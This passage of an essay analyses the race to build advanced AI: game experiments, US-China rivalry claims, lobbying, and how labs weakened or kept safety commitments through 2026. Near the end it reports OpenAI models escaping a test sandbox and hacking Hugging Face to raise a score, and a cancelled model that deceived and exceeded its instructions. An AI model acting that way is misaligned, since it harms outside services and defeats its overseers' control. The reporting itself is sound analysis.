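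Some of the prompts described the executive as believing either that competing firms do better through mutual restraint or that one can gain only at another's expense. These are beliefs about how competition works, which are related to but different from a belief that a particular rival is close. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The results may be useful for predicting how AI agents will behave in a race, but they are poor evidence about the people who run AI companies.

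Role-playing games come closer to the decisions those people face. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies over several imagined years. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2025 that races between players were often destabilising, and that players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Their account draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

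Such games can reveal options and misunderstandings that a two-choice experiment leaves out. But their findings come from facilitators' recollections rather than measurements, and no comparison group played without a race. A game about AI rivalry may also lead players to expect a race and act accordingly.

None of these studies changed what people believed about a rival while keeping the deadline the same, or the other way round. Researchers could adapt the laboratory race to do this by telling some players that their opponent had probably dropped out and others that the race would probably end within two rounds, while keeping the payments the same. The first group would be in roughly the position of the scientists at Los Alamos after Germany's defeat. If its members kept choosing Unsafe at the same rate, fear of losing to the opponent would be a poor explanation, and the higher payment in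 each round a better one.

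## 2017 to 2026: China as the rival

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American officials and military contractors noticed immediately, and a 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. People in the industry later argued that the United States had to reach AGI before China, and by 2026 this was a common reason for not slowing down.

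### Altman's claim about a Chinese project

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman had told American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When the officials asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things", according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one, he promised to send an official his evidence but never did.

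Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project, as Kanchwala (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman told reporters that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way.

Given that answer, Altman may have said something similar. China had just published its plan, and Musk also mentioned it that year as a possible reason for OpenAI to change course, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real plan rather than inventing a project. If the report is right, he still claimed more than Einstein had in 1939, on weaker grounds. Einstein gave specific reasons for suspicion but did not claim that Germany was building a bomb, and he suggested asking private donors for money if the experiments needed it.

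The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed getting world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against one another for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman's aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI. The executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. In a statement printed in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI said the discussions were about how to encourage cooperation between nations. If Clark is right, some of OpenAI's leaders considered starting a race between states to raise money, rather than joining one out of fear.

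### The case for an American lead

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise how important AGI was, and thought it could then catch up by stealing American models and building power stations faster. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity because "the free world's very survival is at stake". His argument did not depend on China already racing. A belief about what a rival will do later is hard to refute, because the rival's inactivity today does not count against it. Frisch and Peierls had a similar reason for not waiting for proof of a German bomb. But they wanted to build in secret, whereas a trillion dollars' worth of data centres would itself alert China.

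Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. He may simply have invested according to his beliefs, but the fund now gives him a financial reason to keep them.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips. He called this an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. The coalition would then use its lead to exert pressure through military superiority and to offer a share of AI's economic benefits to countries that supported the coalition and its promotion of democracy.

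This proposal is more generous than simply trying to win, and it gives a purpose for the lead. But China's leaders would probably regard an offer of prosperity in exchange for democracy as a threat to their own power. If they expected the coalition to succeed, they would have more reason to race than before.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Scientists had joined the original Manhattan Project because of a mistaken belief about a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, cites the recommendation as part of growing calls for government involvement and warns that a national AGI project would be hard to set up and secure.

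By September 2026 people were using China mainly as an argument against a pause. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the reasoning he often heard:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot.

Many of the people who told him this began by saying they were not experts on China. The second step depends on how far behind China is and on what would happen to Chinese progress if America stopped. The third step is a factual claim about China.

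### Lobbying that invokes China

Companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for many different policies. Most of these examples come from Transformer.

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restricting innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Room to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Either America or its adversaries will dominate military AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
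| Opponents of a California safety bill, 2024 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it had powerful AI first | Tighter limits on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser limits on chip exports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over autocratic AI | More data centres and looser copyright rules |

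Anthropic and Nvidia both invoked the rivalry with China, but Anthropic supported export controls on chips and Nvidia opposed them. Each position suited the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. Either company could still be right, but their shared concern about China cannot explain why they disagree.

OpenAI's submission to the government in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. Its requests included tax credits, loans and agreements to stabilise demand for computing capacity (NonZero Newsletter). That May, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Altman testified that his company's mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). He also told the senators that the future of AGI could be almost unimaginably bright, but only with an American-led version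 built on democratic values (Fortune, 2025). The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a scheme to sell its services to foreign governments. In June it warned that the Chinese company Zhipu, a real rival for those customers, was courting governments in developing countries (Axios, *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions*, 2025).

None of this shows that the lobbyists were insincere, and Transformer's article acknowledges that some of them have legitimate concerns. Transformer's own funding illustrates how hard it is to judge motives. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for research groups that helped shape President Biden's policy of containing China.

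### American policy up to December 2026

Biden's government limited Chinese access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because some officials feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. ChatGPT came out the next month, and the prospect of AGI became a bigger concern in the White House. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

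President Trump's officials still described AI as a race, but at first they largely stopped treating AGI as the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. These officials believed strongly that the country had a rival, but not that AGI was near, and they still wanted to remove regulations.

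In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart official talks on AI. The two governments had held none since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify.

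A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Then, on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting gives little more detail, according to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The Americans said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Neither side explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

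These agreements are still too vague to restrain anyone, but they make it harder to claim that China would refuse to discuss limits. However, a government that is behind has an interest in getting the country ahead to slow down.

### Whether the Chinese state is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders, who wanted AI mainly to improve the economy, had not made AGI a national goal. The two researchers saw no sign of a large state investment like the Manhattan Project.

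China's AI+ Initiative, the main statement of its national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a cautious phrase in a long plan. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that no country can win by getting them first and locking everybody else out.

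Transformer makes much the same case, but its author co-wrote the underlying research paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support. Other writers reach similar conclusions. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with state control and with getting AI into every level of the economy. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing wants cheap models that other countries will adopt. Both still describe a contest with America, but one in which building the most powerful system first matters less.

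Published plans are weak evidence against a secret programme, since the United States did not announce the Manhattan Project either. Stronger evidence is that nobody has seen the Chinese government gather the country's computing power in one place, which a large state effort would need. Osaji reports that the new five-year plan centralises control over where data centres go. Choosing where companies build would make such an effort easier to start, but it is not the same as taking over their computers for one enormous training run.

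In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the danger in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion. Still, it suggests that at least part of the Party now takes very powerful AI seriously. A government that does so could decide to race or to accept limits.

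On the public evidence, the Chinese state was competing hard in AI up to December 2026 but was not running a crash programme to build AGI first. This is less certain than what historians now know about Germany, because nobody outside the Chinese government has read its private papers.

### Whether Chinese companies are racing

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they want to build AGI but don't expect it to give anyone power over the world.

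According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first on one independent index in December 2026 among models that anyone can download. The best Chinese models of this kind were some months behind the American leaders. Moonshot had accepted a lower score on a hacking test to limit misuse, so the pursuit of AGI was not its only concern.

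Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for research out of their other businesses. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress to industry constraints and government policy. Low spending is therefore poor evidence of what the companies want, and better evidence of what they can do, because they might spend much more if they could buy the chips.

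Some Chinese scientists also doubt the American route to AGI, which relies on training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, believes a true AGI would have to act in the physical world. A company that took this view would be trying a different approach rather than trailing in the American race, and it might turn out to be right.

A company that stays a few months behind will normally arrive second, so the rivalry belief is false as long as the American companies keep going. It could become true if they stopped. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps its present speed. A three-month American pause would leave the United States ahead, but a two-year pause would not. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models, however, a pause would slow them too, and the United States could pause for more than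 six months without losing its lead. Amodei's worry about slowing down with China close behind is therefore a reasonable objection to a long pause that China does not join, but a much weaker objection to a short one.

The companies within each country are also racing one another. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition inside China, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the real race to AGI is between American companies that use China as a justification. Without Chinese AI, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google.

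### Whether American pressure could start the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. With the payoffs of the trust dilemma, racing is better for America only if the chance that China will race is above one half. Suppose the true chance is 30 per cent. Holding back is then worth 2.1 to America on average, and racing 1.7. If lobbyists convince officials that the chance is 60 per cent, racing appears to be worth 1.4 and holding back only 1.2, so America races. China sees this and races too, because racing is now worth 1 to it and holding back 0. Both countries end up with 1, when they would have had 3 if both had held back, and the American officials take China's response as evidence that they were right about China.

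A little evidence suggests that something like this could happen. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Washington had also kept Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and put a leading Beijing research academy on a trade blacklist. The hydrogen bomb is a precedent, since Soviet leaders put off a larger programme until Truman announced the American one.

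One remark at a conference cannot show that American policy changed Chinese policy. China published its 2017 plan before most of the American pressure began, and its companies want AGI for their own reasons. Export controls could also make the Chinese leadership more determined to build AGI but less able to do so. If the controls hold, they may delay a Chinese programme more than they encourage one.

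### The race that defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* makes an argument that does not depend on whether China is racing. Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that American racers usually make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions:

- **War.** A government that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a strong reason to attack first.
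- **Loss of control.** A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state would be hard for its makers to control, and a race leaves them less time to learn how.
- **The end of democracy.** Whoever commanded such a system could also use it at home, so even a democratic winner might not remain a democracy.

The more decisive the prize, the worse these dangers get, so the racers' best reason for racing is also a reason against it.

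*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, develops the first danger. An American Manhattan Project would need huge data centres that China could see from space. China could respond by spying on the project, then sabotaging its training runs, and finally attacking the data centres. Two of the three writers had done much to spread the idea of a race. Schmidt chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". In January 2025, a few weeks before the paper came out, Wang paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". All three still want America to compete with China, especially in making chips, but not to try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

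Both arguments apply only if China's leaders think superintelligence is close and decisive. If they think AI is more like electricity, they have no reason to bomb a data centre or race for AGI, and the American fear is mistaken. Racing makes most sense if China would try to build superintelligence first but would not go to war to stop someone else from building it. That is possible, since governments have often tolerated a rival's new weapon while they worked on their own. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in 1945, although the United States already had a nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

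Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked what the winner of a race to AGI would do the next day. Suppose America builds AGI and shows it to the world, and an alarmed Chinese government starts a crash programme that will take a year. America could try to wreck the programme by hacking it, seek international approval for air strikes, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy rapid growth until China catches up. If nobody is willing to use the lead to stop the second country, it is hard to see what being first achieves.

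Aschenbrenner would spend part of the lead on safety research and then negotiate from strength. Amodei's coalition would offer to share the benefits. Both plans answer Gwern's question, but they require China to accept terms it would reject today, and the lead might not last long enough for China to accept them. Altman told OpenAI's employees in October 2026 about three endgames that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. This would answer Gwern's question completely, but doing it to China would be an act of war.

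A defender of racing can reply that a year's lead might be worth having even without a plan. AGI could speed up research so much that the leader pulls further ahead, and a country that arrives second may have to accept the winner's terms. This argument depends on how fast AI improves itself after the first success. If the lead compounds, the second country may never catch up, but the makers also have the least time to check that they still control the system. If it doesn't compound, China catches up and the defender still has to answer Gwern's question.

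By September 2026 Altman was recommending that the United States and China cooperate, a change from the contest he had described to the Senate. He told Fortune that each country worried about the other getting superintelligence first, but that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. He proposed shared rules on testing and monitoring, overseen by both countries or an international body, and thought one page would be enough. A page could state the rules, but governments that distrust each other would find oversight much harder to arrange, and without it neither could tell whether the other had stopped taking that risk.

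### What a Strasbourg discovery would look like today

In 1944 private letters found in Strasbourg convinced Goudsmit that Germany had no bomb. The closest equivalent evidence about China would be records of who has its advanced chips and how they are using them, and the leading companies' plans for future training runs. If these showed that the state had not pooled the chips and that no company was preparing a run as large as the largest American ones, the fear that China would build AGI first would lose most of its support. Internal Party papers would help show what the leaders intended, but intentions can change much faster than a country can acquire chips and electricity.

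Some of the evidence is already public, as the German physics journals were. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be odd in a secret race for a decisive weapon, though they may not continue. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models, without releasing it for download. If China's leading researchers suddenly went silent, or the state ordered companies to hand over their computers, that would be evidence of a real race.

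Even evidence as good as Goudsmit's that China had no programme would soon go out of date. Germany was months from defeat and had no time to start again, but China could begin a programme the following year. A better training method might also reduce the number of chips it needed. A country without a programme could steal a finished model by copying its files, which nobody could have done with a bomb. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would therefore have to keep checking, as satellites did after they disproved the missile gap.

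American officials made one such check after Altman's visits in 2017, when they looked for the Chinese Manhattan Project he had described and did not find it. In 2025 OpenAI was still asking the government for help, arguing that China might win.

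## 2023 to 2026: safety measures dropped, delayed and kept

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise because it no longer thought a careful company should stop while others carried on. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written exceptions for this situation into their own safety frameworks. The frameworks are useful evidence about the race-to-build rationale because the companies had to write down in advance what they would do differently if a rival were careless.

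### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrow exception for rivals from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its rules, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By the October 2024 version, the rival no longer had to be malicious. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would still have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

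These changes left the main promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the February 2026 rewrite the most significant update so far. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it expects to carry out whatever others do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

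The lists can differ a great deal. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections like its present ones to more kinds of request and to warn policymakers about the most likely routes to an attack. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model.

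Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark that PC Gamer reprinted. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

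Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It also had a commercial reason to keep competing, having raised $30 billion from investors less than two weeks earlier. It kept some conditional promises, including one to follow the stricter recommendations when it was confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same.

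Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was due to pause at the time, so the promise had not yet restricted it much.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The review *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed it and Anthropic's policy for their "real and costly commitments". In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective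 than the rival's.

These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the document not much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model with "Critical" capabilities, its highest category of danger. Fortune reported criticism that OpenAI had also made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

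In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

Each exception seems reasonable for a single company, because withholding a dangerous system achieves less when a similar one is already available. But if every developer is allowed to lower its standards almost to those of the least careful, one careless company can lower everyone's, which is what Anthropic says it fears. Such an exception also gives a company a reason to believe its rivals are careless, since that belief would let it relax a burdensome rule.

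### Shorter tests and missing reports

Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but kept it from the public. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public that March.

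Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that senior managers had made the decision and had approved only a limited, experimental launch. Google's hurry looks like ordinary commercial rivalry, because a competitor had begun to threaten its search business. Its founders are unlikely to have changed their views about the distant future in those few months, and there is no sign that Google hurried because it thought OpenAI would misuse AGI.

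In May 2024, OpenAI gave its safety staff nine days to test a new model, GPT-4o, because executives wanted to present it before Google's annual conference, according to The Wall Street Journal. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's safety report in August, three months after the release.

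The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. A few days later OpenAI published the framework with the competitor clause, which The Decoder noted combined automated tests with more detailed reviews. Automation can speed up known checks without making them worse, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

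Some companies released models before publishing any safety report. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul promise.

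OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was a better excuse than Google's, because OpenAI had more capable models, but it let the company decide which models counted as frontier.

Elon Musk had been warning about the dangers of AI for more than ten years when his company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025. The company promised a final version within three months but missed the deadline. In July it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card or a final framework until August.

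NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to let AI carry out up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and social risks in new features. Human reviewers had previously had to approve most changes. Meta said that it wanted to streamline decisions, that it would automate only low-risk ones, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. According to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. These were mostly risks from ordinary products, so the case suggests that a company can have reasons to shorten reviews even without a race to build AGI.

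### People who left

When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but said Google had acted responsibly. He was also 75 and had other reasons to retire.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, which strengthened its safety research at OpenAI's expense but left the number of competitors unchanged.

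Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. Rotblat had been ordered to keep silent when he left Los Alamos, but Kokotajlo was able to explain why he left, and he helped organise the open letter from AI company employees that June.

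Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, blamed the race more directly. In January 2025 he wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Even if one laboratory wanted to develop AGI responsibly, he argued, others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up. He also wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family and retire.

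Anthropic also lost a safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards. He resigned in February 2026, two weeks before the company withdrew its promise to pause. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no specific decision, so his letter is weak evidence about the policy.

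These people knew the companies from the inside, and some gave up money to leave. But they worked on safety, so they were more likely than most of their colleagues to see a shortage of time or computing power as a failure. Others stayed and asked for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies supported a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

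### When companies held back

That July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test. Fortune reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other services. They were trying to get a higher score on the test.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. It had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity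 if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alarm.

OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to slow down. TechSpot reported that just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that didn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Another break-in would have been bad for a sale. But the delay gave competitors time to gain ground. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Gizmodo reported that in June Anthropic had said slowing development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible.

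OpenAI's rivals were presumably about as close in August as in June, but there was new evidence that its own models were dangerous. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies hold back out of self-interest once the risk of disaster is high enough.

OpenAI's framework also had an effect, though it delayed a new model, Astra, by weeks rather than stopping it. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and slowed its development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level, and the company released it that month with stronger safeguards.

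On 28 September OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The same day, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

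Giving up a finished model was a sacrifice for OpenAI, but a limited one. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more the week before the cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month it also said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

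OpenAI now wants its competitors to accept similar delays. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from another controlled environment. But they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

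That September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks without waiting for China or its American competitors. This does not refute Bessent, because a national pause would be a much larger step, but it shows that a leading developer can pause briefly on its own.

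Moonshot, one of the Chinese competitors, showed some restraint the next month. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the company gave up part of a large gain. This precaution matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor it or take it back.

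In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026, a few days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to remove limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials often justified military AI by pointing to China, but the company kept its limits and lost federal business as a result.

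### The reasons side by side

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Rival named | Appeal to how near the technology was | Appeal to later generations | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2023: opened Bard despite reviewers' warnings | A limited experiment | None in its reply; the press named OpenAI and Microsoft | No | No | Protecting its search business |
| OpenAI, May 2024: nine days to test GPT-4o | Denied cutting corners | Google, in press reports | No | No | Getting attention before Google's conference |
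| Google, March 2025: model card weeks late | An experimental release | None | No | No | Reaching users sooner |
| OpenAI, April 2025: competitor clause | A rival might change the risks | Any frontier developer | No | No | Not losing sales to careless rivals |
| Meta, May 2025: automated risk reviews | Streamlining decisions | None | No | No | Faster product launches |
| xAI, July 2025: released Grok 4 without a safety report | None published | None | No | No | Selling subscriptions |
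| Anthropic, February 2026: withdrew its promise to pause | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | Competitors in general | The "rapid advance of AI" | No | Staying competitive for customers and investors |
| Anthropic, February 2026: kept limits on military use | Unreliable weapons and threats to civil liberties | None | No | No | Lost government business |
| OpenAI, August 2026: paused some training | Its models had hacked other companies | None | Capabilities "rapidly accelerating" | No | Delays, but perhaps more trust from investors |
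| OpenAI, September 2026: cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and ignoring instructions | None | No | No | Lost or delayed sales |
| Moonshot, October 2026: removed cyberattack material | Limiting misuse | None | No | No | A lower test score |

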